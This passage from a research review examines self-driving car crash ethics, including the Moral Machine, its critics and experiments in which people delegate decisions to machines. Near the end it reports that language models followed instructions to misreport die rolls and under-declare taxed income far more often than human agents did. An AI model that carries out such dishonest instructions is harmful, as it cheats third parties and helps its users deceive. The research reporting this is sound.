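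Krügel and Uhl conclude that people are more altruistic when facing a risk than when facing certain death, and that the social dilemma may therefore be milder in ordinary traffic. They give the example of a burning building, which a person may be more willing to enter to save a child if there is some chance of surviving. But people could be equally altruistic in both situations and still produce this result, because the sacrifice in this task is so small.

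In an example with invented numbers, an AV drives between a car carrying five people and a car carrying one. The chance of hitting each car changes exponentially as the AV moves towards or away from it. If *x* is the AV's distance from the middle towards the emptier car, in suitable units, the rider's own risk is proportional to e^*x* + e^−*x*. Expected deaths, including the rider's, are proportional to 2e^*x* + 6e^−*x*, since a collision with the emptier car kills two people and a collision with the fuller car kills six. The table shows where three riders would put the AV.

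| Weight the rider gives a stranger's life | Change in the rider's own risk | Change in expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | None |
| A twentieth of their own | Up 0.4% | Down 4% |
| The same as their own | Up 15% | Down 13% |

The rider in the middle row values ten strangers' lives together at only half of the rider's own, and so would refuse to hit a barrier to save them. The rider still moves the AV over, because the first small step away from the safest position adds almost nothing to the rider's own risk. Someone can therefore prefer a self-protective car in the barrier scenario and still be considerate in traffic.

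The actual moves were also small. On a 99-step scale, participants who imagined being in the AV moved it about 1.6 steps further from the fuller car for each extra person in that car, compared with about 2.2 steps when the AV was empty. The difference was not statistically significant, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that people gave others as much room when their own lives were at risk.

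Krügel and Uhl asked where the car should drive, which is a moral question, so the answers should be compared with the American moral ratings, which also didn't depend on who was in the car. Krügel and Uhl instead contrast the answers with the American finding that people would rather buy a car that protects them. The experiment extends step 1 from unavoidable crashes to everyday risks but doesn't test step 3. A participant might think that the AV should keep away from the fuller car and still buy a model that always stays in the middle.

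### Drivers in virtual reality

Researchers have also tried to make the danger feel more real. In *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018) put people in a virtual car on a mountain road and gave them four seconds to choose between driving into a group of people and driving towards a chasm. The screen went black just before the impact, so participants couldn't be sure that anyone had died.

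Of the 189 participants in the analysis, 52% drove towards the chasm to save two people. The figure rose to 63% for four people and about 70% for five or more. Each participant faced every group size, so the researchers could look for consistent types. About 39% always sacrificed themselves, 20% never did, and 17% began to do so once the group was large enough. The rest followed no clear pattern. A market of such people would have customers for both kinds of car, as the Japanese survey also suggested.

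In *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019) describe this work as an elaboration of a virtual-driving study by Faulhaber and colleagues, so the two should probably not count as separate evidence for self-sacrifice.

Virtual driving is vivid but not dangerous, and Bergmann and colleagues acknowledge that it may not trigger the instinct to survive. They add that participants may have simply compared numbers, since they saw one group size after another. Most participants were students, and the average age was 24. The bigger problem for the present question is that participants were steering with four seconds to react, which is very different from choosing a program in advance as a buyer.

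Kallioinen and colleagues report that, in a direct comparison by Luzuriaga and colleagues, people who programmed a self-driving car were more willing to endanger its occupants than people who drove in a simulator. If that holds generally, the virtual-driving results understate how willing people would be to program a car to sacrifice its occupants. But neither task involved buying a car, so these experiments can't show whether people would make the same choice as buyers.

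Kallioinen and colleagues had 184 people watch virtual-reality crashes as a passenger, a pedestrian or an onlooker. To spare the pedestrians, the car had to veer towards either a parked van or a cliff. According to Mayer and colleagues' summary, passengers and pedestrians disagreed only where serious harm to the passenger seemed likely. This fits the idea that the conflict weakens as the danger to the passenger falls, although the participants were again judging what was acceptable.

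### What a purchase would involve

None of these experiments reproduces a purchase, but some of the changes make the question more like one. A buyer has plenty of time, can keep the choice private and faces only a tiny risk from the crash rule. Having more time made people somewhat less willing to sacrifice the passenger, and privacy made no measurable difference to moral judgements. Giving people both viewpoints is the only change shown to make them more willing to buy the utilitarian car, but it did so by making them unsure whether they would be inside or outside the car. The gap between approval and purchase stayed about as wide as before.

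Lowering the risk is the most promising change, because the original scenario badly overstated the risk of owning a car. But nobody in these experiments had to choose between cars that differed only by a tiny risk. Krügel and Uhl suggest a follow-up in which participants lose real money whenever "their" vehicle has a collision. If those participants first chose which program the vehicle runs, the follow-up would test step 3.

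## The Moral Machine and its critics

In June 2016, the month the *Science* article appeared, its three authors and several colleagues opened a website called the Moral Machine, where visitors judged pairs of imagined crashes involving self-driving cars. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed the 39.6 million judgments that some 2.3 million people had made by December 2017. The sample was more than a hundred times the size of Morita and Managi's in Japan. But visitors judged only what a car should do, not which car they would buy, so the results bear on steps 1 and 2 of the five-step inference, that people think the utilitarian car more moral and want others to have it, and hardly at all on step 3.

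### How the website worked

Every crash on the site begins with a self-driving car whose brakes have suddenly failed. The player sees two pictures, one of the car staying on course and one of it swerving. Each outcome kills one group of one to five characters and spares another. The player answers the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on a picture. After 13 crashes, the site shows players a summary of their choices next to the average of everyone else's.

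The Moral Machine has 20 characters, including a pregnant woman, a baby in a stroller, an executive, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Each session has 13 crashes. Twelve test six traits, with two crashes for each: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other is entirely random. The site also randomises which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing on green, on red or with no signal. This gives about 26 million possible crashes, not counting the fully random ones.

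A single answer on the Moral Machine doesn't reveal the player's reason for it. Suppose a car carrying only men is heading for a concrete barrier and can avoid it only by swerving into the same number of women on a crossing. A player who lets the car hit the barrier may be favouring women, favouring pedestrians or preferring that the car do nothing. The site can separate these motives because it shows other players versions in which the women are in the car or the barrier is in the path of the swerve.

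| In the car | On the crossing | Who dies if the car stays on course | Players who spare the pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Passengers | 68% |
| Men | Women | Pedestrians | 62% |
| Women | Men | Passengers | 58% |
| Women | Men | Pedestrians | 52% |

Averaged over the four versions, players spare the pedestrians 60% of the time and the passengers 40%, so the effect of being a pedestrian is 0.20. A preference for women or for inaction can't explain this effect, because men and women are on the crossing equally often and staying on course kills pedestrians as often as passengers. The same four versions give an effect of 0.10 for being female and 0.06 for inaction.

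Awad and colleagues call this quantity the average marginal component effect. It is the probability that players spare a group with some attribute minus the probability that they spare a group without it, averaged over the combinations of the other attributes. Passengers can't jaywalk, so players' feelings about jaywalkers would have distorted the comparison between passengers and pedestrians. The researchers therefore estimated the pedestrian effect only from scenarios that made players choose between the two groups and had no crossing signal.

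### A weak preference for pedestrians

The three largest effects were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The effect for youth was 0.49, so players spared the younger group about three times in four. The effect for number ranked just above it and comes from crashes where players chose between a group and the same group with one to four extra members.

Players also preferred pedestrians to passengers, but this was the second smallest of the nine effects, and Awad and colleagues call it weak. Only the preference for inaction was smaller, at 0.06, or a split of 53 to 47.

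Some of this weakness comes from the design. In nearly every crash, the two groups also differed in age, gender or some other trait, and players who cared about that trait could choose by it regardless of who was in the car. Awad and colleagues expected that including crashes between similar groups, and giving them equal weight, would halve the effects of five of the six traits and increase the pedestrian effect. The ranking therefore reflects choices in which several traits varied at once, and doesn't measure how players would weigh a passenger against an otherwise identical pedestrian.

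The average Moral Machine player gave passengers slightly less weight than pedestrians, whereas a self-protective car gives its passenger absolute priority. The direction of the players' preference matters more here than its size. Since players also strongly preferred to save more lives, they would presumably have approved of a car that sacrifices its passenger for a larger group.

The low approval (23%) in Study 2 for sacrificing one passenger to save one pedestrian could have come from a preference for the passenger or from a dislike of swerving. The Moral Machine separates these motives, and on average its players showed no preference for passengers and only a slight preference for inaction. However, the pedestrians were on a crossing, as in Frank and colleagues' experiments, so players had less reason to blame them.

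Players judged as onlookers and weren't asked to imagine that they or their relatives were in the car. Awad and colleagues note that their earlier work found no strong effect of such relationships on moral preferences, though Study 3 suggests that these relationships affect purchases. The evidence for step 2 is also indirect. Someone who says what "the self-driving car" should do is probably thinking of cars in general, including other people's, but the site never asked specifically about other people's cars.

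Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by their answers into a Western, an Eastern and a Southern cluster. The clusters differed in several ways, but the weak preference for pedestrians was about the same in all three. These averages can still hide differences within a cluster. Japan and China are both in the Eastern cluster, yet most of Takaguchi and colleagues' Japanese respondents chose a car that puts pedestrians first, while Liu and Liu's Chinese respondents favoured the self-protective car.

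### Later versions

The website also offered three traditional trolley cases, Switch, Loop and Bridge. Switch is Thomson's bystander case, and in Bridge the only way to stop the trolley is to push somebody into its path. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed 70,000 people's responses to three such dilemmas. People in every country ranked the three sacrifices in the same order of acceptability, which the researchers attribute to basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms. But the share who accepted sacrificing one person to save several in each case varied substantially between countries, which suggests caution about applying the American approval figures in step 1 elsewhere. None of the three cases endangers the person deciding, so they can't show how people weigh their own lives.

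Much of the recent work with the Moral Machine's dilemmas tests language models. Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, found that Google's PaLM 2 strongly favoured pedestrians while Meta's Llama 2 favoured passengers. All the models in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) favoured passengers. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, compared 75 model configurations with the human averages and found that larger models were closer to them, but a tenfold increase in size reduced the distance by only about 21%. That distance combines all nine preferences, so a model can be closer overall without agreeing with people about passengers. These experiments measure the preferences of models, not buyers, and would matter to buyers only if a manufacturer let such a model decide what a car does in a crash.

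### Who played

The players were not chosen to represent their countries. About 70% were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. A sample of millions makes the averages very precise, but only for the sort of person who visits such a site.

Awad and colleagues reply that their players probably resemble the internet-connected people who are interested in driverless cars and likely to adopt them early. That would be a good argument if the questions had been about buying the cars, but it is less helpful for deciding how the cars should treat everyone on the road, including pedestrians who will never own one.

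They also point out that the answers fit what researchers already knew about the countries. For example, the more culturally similar a country is to the United States, the more its players' choices resembled those of American players, with a correlation of 0.49. The answers are therefore unlikely to be mostly noise, but a biased sample from each country could produce the same pattern.

Awad and colleagues ran a more direct check using only American players who had filled in an optional survey. They grouped these players by age, gender, income and education, then gave more weight to groups that were underrepresented on the site compared with census data. Most of the results barely changed. Of the nine effects, only the preference for pedestrians over passengers changed direction or rank.

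That exception is a problem for using the project as evidence about passengers, and the weighting can't correct for differences between visitors to the site and non-visitors of the same sex, age, income and education. We therefore can't be confident that a representative sample of Americans would favour pedestrians at all. But Step 1 requires only that people think saving several lives justifies sacrificing the passenger, and the preference for saving more lives remained strong after the re-weighting.

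Some evidence also suggests that players answered differently from participants in an ordinary experiment. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) compares the two groups on crashes that involve a criminal and a dog. Players saved the criminal 37% to 50% of the time, depending on the crossing signal, compared with 63% to 68% among the experiment's 326 participants. Awad and colleagues describe the site as a "serious game", and some visitors may have treated it mainly as a game. The comparison doesn't involve passengers, so it is unclear whether playfulness affected answers about them.

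### Forced choices

Moral Machine players always had to choose which group would die. Someone who thought a car should ignore gender could express this only by ignoring gender in every choice they made. If they leaned slightly towards saving women when the groups were otherwise alike, the analysis would record a preference for saving women.

In 2019 the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray put eight general questions to 2,352 people in the United States and Britain for *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020). One question was whether programmers should make cars kill men to save women or kill women to save men. About half of the participants had only those two options, and 87.7% of them chose to save women. The others could also choose to treat the two groups equally, and 97.9% did so. Bigman and Gray conclude that people want cars to treat lives equally, and that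 the Moral Machine made it look as if they didn't because it left out that option.

Equal treatment was the most common answer to seven of the eight questions, including the one about passengers and pedestrians. The exception was the question about whether to save more people or fewer.

Together, the two answers favor the utilitarian car over the self-protective one. A car that gives each person equal weight and also saves the greater number will kill one passenger to save ten pedestrians, as the utilitarian car would. Bigman and Gray's results therefore support step 1 at least as well as the Moral Machine's do. However, participants answered each question separately. Some may have meant that a car should take no notice of who is inside it, and others that it should choose at random.

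In a reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues object to the wording of the answer options. The first two mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating people equally. The third could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill" men and women. In a second study, Bigman and Gray had used a less flattering third option, which said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. On half of the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study, but 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender.

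Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from the website. After a session, players could set nine sliders to show how much each factor should matter, with the midpoint standing for equal treatment. Among the 585,531 who moved at least one slider, the midpoint was the most common position for passengers versus pedestrians, as it was for gender, fitness, social status and inaction, but not for number or age. The site had preset each slider to match its estimate of the player's choices, which may have kept some final positions closer to the forced choices.

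The results of the two methods differ sharply on age, since about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. The results agree on the two questions that matter for the utilitarian car. Most people want to save the greater number, and the most common view is that it should not matter whether someone is inside the car.

In a third study, Bigman and Gray asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk, while the other's also depended on people's age, gender and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9% of participants. This is closer to step 2 than anything on the Moral Machine site, because it concerns which cars people want around them. But the study didn't include a car that always protects its passenger, and participants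 were again choosing which cars to allow on the road, not which car to buy.

### Crashes that may never happen

Other critics object to using such dilemmas at all. *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, a 2020 article by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, argues that they are too contrived to be useful in practice and are the wrong method for making decisions about safety, and that engineers and policymakers should not rely on them. A later article, *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles*, focuses on how AVs behave in ordinary driving. At least one company building the cars had not adopted the dilemmas either. According to *Autonomous Accidents*, Karl Iagnemma of the self-driving car company nuTonomy said in 2016 that it had no procedure for ethical decisions in the usual sense, and that he knew of no other group that did.

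Another concern is that discussing these crashes does harm. Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, argue that the project hinders the technology. If so, it could lead to far more deaths than any crash rule would prevent. Willingness to buy fell in Takaguchi and colleagues' survey, which is consistent with this argument, but the idea of a uniform rule may have caused the fall instead.

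Awad and colleagues answer that nobody knows how common the dilemmas are. A driver who dies in a crash can't report having faced a choice, and one who survives may not have noticed it. They add that society should agree on a rule in advance however rare the cases are. This is true but not very persuasive, because the time and attention needed to agree on a rule might save more lives if spent on better brakes and sensors.

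Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan gave a better answer in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (2019). As Kallioinen and colleagues summarise it, a trolley dilemma mainly represents a conflict that shows up in statistics, and only secondarily a real crash. Self-driving cars will probably change who is at risk. For example, total deaths might fall while pedestrians make up a larger share of the victims.

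Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers in some region cause 100 deaths a year among car occupants and 100 among pedestrians. A manufacturer has two versions of its software, which differ slightly in how close the car drives to the kerb and how early it slows near crossings.

| | Deaths in cars | Pedestrian deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Version A | 40 | 80 | 120 |
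| Version B | 70 | 40 | 110 |

Versions A and B are both much safer than human drivers for everybody. Neither ever has to decide whom to kill, and an engineer who examined any single crash would find only a car that failed to stop in time. But choosing A over B results in 30 fewer deaths among people in cars and 40 more among pedestrians. Over millions of journeys, small choices about distance and speed can shift risk between road users in this way. Bull bars, the rigid frames on the front of some vehicles, also do this, without any software.

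This reply refutes the claim that there is nothing to decide, but it doesn't show that the Moral Machine is a good guide to the decision. Players saw particular people who were certain to die, whereas engineers adjust tiny risks to strangers. Krügel and Uhl found that people asked to position an autonomous vehicle in traffic were willing to accept some extra risk to its passenger. Awad and colleagues concede that outcomes known with certainty are technologically unrealistic, but say they needed them to keep the project manageable.

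The effects the project measured are also the wrong kind of number for choosing between the two versions. A regulator who wanted to follow public opinion would need to know how many extra deaths in cars people would accept to prevent 40 pedestrian deaths. An average effect for pedestrians indicates only how often players favoured them in the mixture of crashes on the site. Ordinary buyers could not easily act on the difference between A and B either, because they would not see it in the showroom unless somebody published the figures.

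### Whether votes can settle ethics

Some researchers have proposed using the players' answers to make decisions. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) treats 1.3 million players as voters. The system learns a model of each voter's preferences, combines the models, and picks the outcome that the voters would supposedly choose in a new dilemma. The data contain about 18.3 million comparisons, or roughly 14 per voter. Each outcome has 22 features, so the model of any one person must be rough. The paper acknowledges that the method can't be fully checked on these data, because nobody knows what the 1.3 million voters would have chosen together.

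*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects to drawing ethical conclusions from such data. What people prefer is a fact about them, and facts of that kind alone don't establish what is right. Players may also have chosen out of prejudice or personal taste, in which case their choices don't measure utility in the ethical sense, so a researcher can't simply assume that satisfying their preferences maximises utility and is right for that reason.

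Moral Machine players tended to save executives over homeless people when they chose between crashes, but when they used sliders to state their preferences, their most common answer was to treat the two equally. A car that followed their crash choices would discriminate by social status in a way that many of the same people reject.

Awad and colleagues largely accept the objection. They write that the public's preferences should not necessarily be the main arbiter of policy, but that policymakers should know about them. Their example is a rule that a German government commission proposed in 2017, which forbids cars to distinguish between victims by age. They say that officials who keep the rule should be ready to explain it and to face public anger when a car kills a child to save someone older, but they don't say that Germany should change it.

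This criticism barely weakens the five-step inference, because step 1 is a claim about what people judge to be moral, which would be true even if they judged badly. The researchers' further defence of studying public opinion, which *The Moral Psychology of AI* calls the "ethical opt-out", is more relevant. People can refuse to use a machine whose moral program they dislike, so even a perfect program does no good if nobody adopts it.

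The Moral Machine didn't test which programs people would accept in a car they use themselves. The American surveys in "The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles" give a reason to find out, because they suggested that people may approve of a car and still hesitate to buy it. If that is right, a manufacturer that programmed its cars to match the judgments of 2.3 million onlookers could lose customers.

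## Experiments in which people instruct a machine to act for them

In some experiments, people instruct a machine that then acts for them, usually in a game where their own payoff is at stake. Moral Machine players, by contrast, judged cars that would never carry them. Because the people in these experiments are principals and the machines are their delegates, the results are relevant to step 5 of the inference, that people choosing AI agents will choose the way car buyers supposedly do.

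Most of these experiments compare people who instruct a machine with people who do the same task themselves. This shows whether delegating makes people more or less selfish, but not whether the machine acts fairly, because someone can instruct a machine to be a little more generous than they would be and still tell it to put them first.

### Air conditioning and bargaining

In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019) studied a much milder conflict than a fatal crash. Across five experiments, 1,225 people decided whether a car should run its air conditioning for comfort or leave it off to help the environment. The game was a four-player prisoner's dilemma, similar to the earlier example with four car owners.

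In the first experiment, according to Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?*, 96 Americans decided ten times, after the car had come to a stop, whether to turn off the air conditioning. Half decided in the moment and half programmed the car in advance. Those who programmed the car turned the air conditioning off significantly more often, regardless of how selfish or selfless they rated themselves.

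Gratch said in a USC Institute for Creative Technologies press release, *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019), that the team had expected the opposite. Earlier work on human go-betweens had suggested that people represented by an AI would care less about others. The researchers propose that selfish short-term rewards stand out less to someone writing a program than to someone sitting in a stopped car, and their second experiment supported this. The other three experiments, according to Carne's summary in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*, showed that the effect survived when people could reprogram the car during the game, that people adjusted their programs to how the other players had behaved, and that the effect also appeared in an abstract game without cars.

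The abstract game is the most useful for step 5, because it rules out the explanation that people merely wanted to look environmentally friendly. But participants in the simulated car didn't get hot, so a driver stuck in traffic in August has a stronger reason than they did to override a program that benefits others.

*The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* reports the same effect among Chinese participants, who cooperated more when they programmed the car in advance. When the car came with a default setting that participants could change, a more cooperative default led to more cooperation at the end. A manufacturer that chooses the default may therefore greatly influence how selfish its customers' machines are.

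The same American team had already studied bargaining in *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018), which started from two competing ideas. Acting through an agent puts distance between people, and people tend to treat distant others less fairly. But writing instructions requires thinking about every situation that might arise, including the other side's position, which may bring norms such as fairness to mind.

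They tested these ideas with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. Both get their shares if the responder accepts, and neither gets anything otherwise. Proposers usually offer 40% to 50%, and responders usually reject offers of about 20%. The researchers also used the impunity game, in which the proposer keeps their share even if the responder refuses, so a purely selfish proposer would offer nothing. Proposers offered more when they acted through an agent than when they dealt with the other player directly.

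In the ultimatum game, responders who acted through an agent were more likely to refuse unfair offers. In a longer negotiation over several issues, against a counterpart who kept making unfair offers, people with agents were less likely to reach an agreement. De Melo and colleagues count all of these results as greater fairness. The higher offers benefit the other side, but the refusals are ambiguous. Refusing a bad offer in the ultimatum game upholds a norm at the principal's expense, while refusing one in a negotiation could simply be tough bargaining for the principal. If every agent behaved this way, they would close fewer deals with unfair counterparts.

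In another of the 2018 experiments, some people stated in advance how they would respond to every possible offer, without using an agent. They refused unfair offers much as people with agents did. The effect therefore seems to come from deciding ahead of time, and it might disappear if a person approved each of an AI agent's steps as it came up.

Programming a negotiator doesn't reliably make people fairer. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) cites three studies in which people designed agents for negotiation or trading. The agents behaved more like the self-interested players of game theory than people do when they bargain in person.

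### Programming a car to risk its owner

In 2021, de Melo and colleagues applied the programming method to the passenger-sacrifice scenario. Participants programmed whether a car in a tunnel would hit the wall, endangering its driver, or carry on into five pedestrians. They then watched a simulation of the car following their instructions. They believed three other owners were programming cars at the same time, but the other owners were computer scripts. All 681 participants were Americans recruited on Mechanical Turk, and no money depended on their choices.

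Most participants chose to hit the wall, which endangered only the driver, rather than five pedestrians. In the first experiment, with 94 people, the driver and the pedestrians faced the same risk of serious injury, which ranged from 10% to 90%. Fewer people chose the wall as this risk rose. Someone who only wanted to minimise injuries would have chosen it at every level, so participants evidently gave their own safety extra weight when the risk was high. In the second experiment, with 276 people, the two risks varied separately, and participants were more willing to hit the wall when their own risk was low or the pedestrians' risk was high.

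The third experiment gives a rough idea of how much weight people gave themselves relative to strangers. For each level of risk to the driver, 111 participants could say how high the pedestrians' risk would have to be before the car should hit the wall. Because there were five pedestrians, someone who cared equally about everyone would switch once each pedestrian's risk passed a fifth of the driver's. Someone who cared a fifth as much about a stranger as about themselves would switch when the risks were equal. The average switching point was below the driver's risk at every level, so the average participant seems to have given a stranger more than a fifth of the weight they gave themselves. In the earlier example with ten pedestrians, an owner needed to give each stranger only a tenth of the weight they gave themselves to prefer keeping the utilitarian car.

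The fourth experiment tested Gogoll and Müller's prediction that everyone will end up with a self-protective setting because moral owners won't let selfish ones exploit them. De Melo and colleagues gave 200 people a crash scenario with a 90% risk to the driver. Some participants read that 55% to 85% of people in previous studies had chosen to hit the wall, depending on the pedestrians' risk, and saw most of the other owners choose it too. The rest read that only 5% to 35% had done so, and saw most of the other owners drive on.

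People chose the wall more often when others did, and seeing selfish settings made them more selfish, which supports part of the prediction. But many participants still chose the wall when most others didn't, which is enough to keep everyone from gradually switching to self-protection.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of owners choose the utilitarian setting, which steers the car into the wall, when nobody else does, and 70% choose it when everybody else does, with the share rising steadily in between. If everyone starts with that setting, the share falls to 70%, then 61%, then 58%, and settles at about 57%. If nobody starts with it, the share rises to 40%, then 52%, and settles at the same 57%. The utilitarian setting would disappear only if no owner would choose it when everyone else's car was self-protective.

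A purely selfish owner would also have ignored other owners' settings, because those settings don't change how badly hitting the wall would hurt the owner. But participants lost nothing when others exploited them, and three crashes gave them little opportunity to grow resentful. The experiment also can't separate conformity from reciprocity, since participants learned both what people usually do and what the other owners had just done.

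### Averting a shared loss

Fernández Domingos and colleagues used a game called the collective-risk dilemma. Six players each start with 40 units of experimental currency and pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, there is a 90% chance that they all lose everything. The group reaches the target exactly if every member pays 2 units per round.

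When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups succeeded. When they chose one of five programs to play for them, 13 of 15 groups succeeded, and when they set up a program themselves, 7 of 8 did. In total, 20 of the 23 groups that delegated succeeded, but if delegation had no effect, an advantage at least this large would still arise by chance about one time in six.

The programs are better evidence of what people wanted. Of the 48 people who set one up, only about 8% made it contribute nothing in every round, while 31% had it contribute 2 units every time and 41% had it contribute when the other players gave too little.

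But a selfish principal could also want a program that contributes. If the other five players pay in a total of 100 units, a player who pays the last 20 is certain to keep 20, while one who pays nothing has a 10% chance of keeping 40, worth 4 on average. So contributing is better for anyone who expects the others to pay their share. The car case is different because a self-protective car lowers its owner's risk of dying whatever others drive.

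In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) removed this advantage by lowering the risk of loss to 50%. They put 460 people into groups of four with a target of 80 coins. A player whose 20 coins would complete the target can pay and keep 20, or pay nothing and have a 50% chance of keeping 40, so both choices are worth 20 coins on average.

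People still programmed their agents generously, and the agents contributed something in more rounds than people who played for themselves. But the groups with agents were no more successful. When players could contribute any whole number from 0 to 4, about half of the groups with agents reached the target, compared with 91% of the groups without. People programmed their agents to contribute roughly the right total, but their groups often missed the target because nobody could correct a program once the game had started.

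The same group's 2024 paper, *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma*, had argued from evolutionary theory that committing to a wrong delegate is better than making mistakes when acting directly. The 91% success rate suggests that people who can adjust in every round may not make enough mistakes for this to matter.

Terrucha and colleagues then had all participants play an unannounced second game. After failing the first game, people with agents reprogrammed them to contribute more, while groups of people playing for themselves tended to contribute less. The researchers suggest that people who decide in advance are in a "cold" state of mind and hold fewer grudges. They also note that people may see low contributions as a mistake when they come from an agent but as selfishness when they come from a person. Either explanation is plausible, but the contrast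 is not very reliable because only seven groups of people playing for themselves had failed the first game.

Trust was lower when people and programs played together. Fernández Domingos and colleagues formed 16 groups, each with three people and three programs, using programs from groups that had succeeded. In the groups that failed, 80% of the human players thought people had contributed more than the programs, although the programs had contributed slightly more. If people also tend to match what others do, as in the 2021 car experiment, mistaken suspicions like this could lead them to set up more selfish delegates.

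### Harm to a pedestrian

Other experiments suggest that people find it easier to be selfish when a machine acts for them. Gill (2020), in *Blame It on the Self-Driving Car*, asked people to choose between serious harm to themselves and serious harm to one pedestrian. Some imagined driving an ordinary car, and others riding in an AV. Most chose to swerve in both cases, but the odds of staying on course and hitting the pedestrian were nearly twice as high in the AV, according to Research Outreach's *Uncomfortable ethics for autonomous vehicles* (2022). For example, if 20% of drivers would stay on course, doubling the odds would raise the figure to 33% for AV passengers.

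Gill tried to make the dilemma more real by showing participants more vivid pictures of the harm and by having them put their arms in freezing water. Neither changed the result much. Gill's five studies support the explanation that passengers attribute responsibility to the car, whereas drivers know that they would be hitting the pedestrian themselves.

These participants said what a car should do with them in it, but they did not instruct it. By contrast, people who programmed a car in Luzuriaga and colleagues' experiment were more willing to endanger its occupants than people who drove in a simulator. The two results are compatible if responsibility explains the difference, since a passenger can blame the car for its actions more easily than the person who programmed it can.

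The effect was weaker when the car would hit five pedestrians or a child. With one pedestrian, saving oneself doesn't increase the total harm. Gill's result is therefore good evidence that a machine gives people an excuse, but the excuse seems to have less effect in crashes where the utilitarian and self-protective cars behave differently.

### Telling a machine to cheat

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that delegation encourages selfishness. Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan, two of the researchers behind the original car surveys, also worked on it. In the main task, participants saw ten die rolls and reported them, earning one US cent for each point reported. The true rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents, while one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

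Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a simple program to report them. The table shows how many were honest with each method.

| Method of reporting | What counted as honest | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting each roll in person | Every report matches the roll | About 95% |
| Writing a rule for each face of the die | Every rule gives the true number | About 75% |
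| Choosing one of three sets of examples to train the program | Choosing the accurate set | About 50% |
| Setting a seven-notch dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | Choosing the accuracy end | About 15% |

This first experiment had 597 participants. In a repeat with 801, people with access to a program could choose whether to use it. About half did, and their honesty was almost the same as in the first experiment.

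Köbis and colleagues argue that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who turns a dial towards profit gets the same false report as someone who writes the rule "if the die shows 1, report 6", but without having to spell out the lie.

The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a participant who chose at random would have counted as honest 14% of the time, compared with a third of the time when choosing among the three sets of training examples. The direction of the effect is still secure, because Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured the size of the reported rolls instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

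Some participants may also have asked for profit without thinking of it as a request to lie. That would make the result more relevant to AI agents, because a person who tells an agent to get the best possible price also leaves the agent to decide how.

### Language models as delegates

In a later experiment, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a language model. The writers classified about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating. That share was about the same as when people wrote explicit rules, and there was no evidence that people asked the machine to cheat more than they asked the human to.

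The main difference was that the language models followed instructions to cheat fully more often than human agents did. Human agents complied about 25% to 40% of the time across two tasks, even though refusing cost them money. The models complied about 95% of the time in the die-roll task and about 60% of the time in the other task, in which participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income. The researchers taxed the declared income at 35% for the Red Cross. Participants had intended their machine agents to declare 82.9% of their income and their human agents 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

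Replacing human delegates with machines could thus lead to more selfish outcomes even if principals wanted the same things as before, because human delegates sometimes refuse to follow instructions. The size of the increase depends on the model, and the four that Köbis and colleagues tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) have all been superseded. The most effective remedy was to add an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of each user's instructions. General reminders about honesty worked less well, which is a problem for a developer who can't foresee every task.

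The results are less worrying when language models make decisions in economic games. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people could hand their decisions to a model. When the other player could not tell whether a model was deciding, people handed over about 41% of their decisions, but payoffs were about the same as when everybody knew they were dealing with a person. When delegation was visible, the other players treated the model about equally well whether someone had chosen to use it or it had taken over at random.

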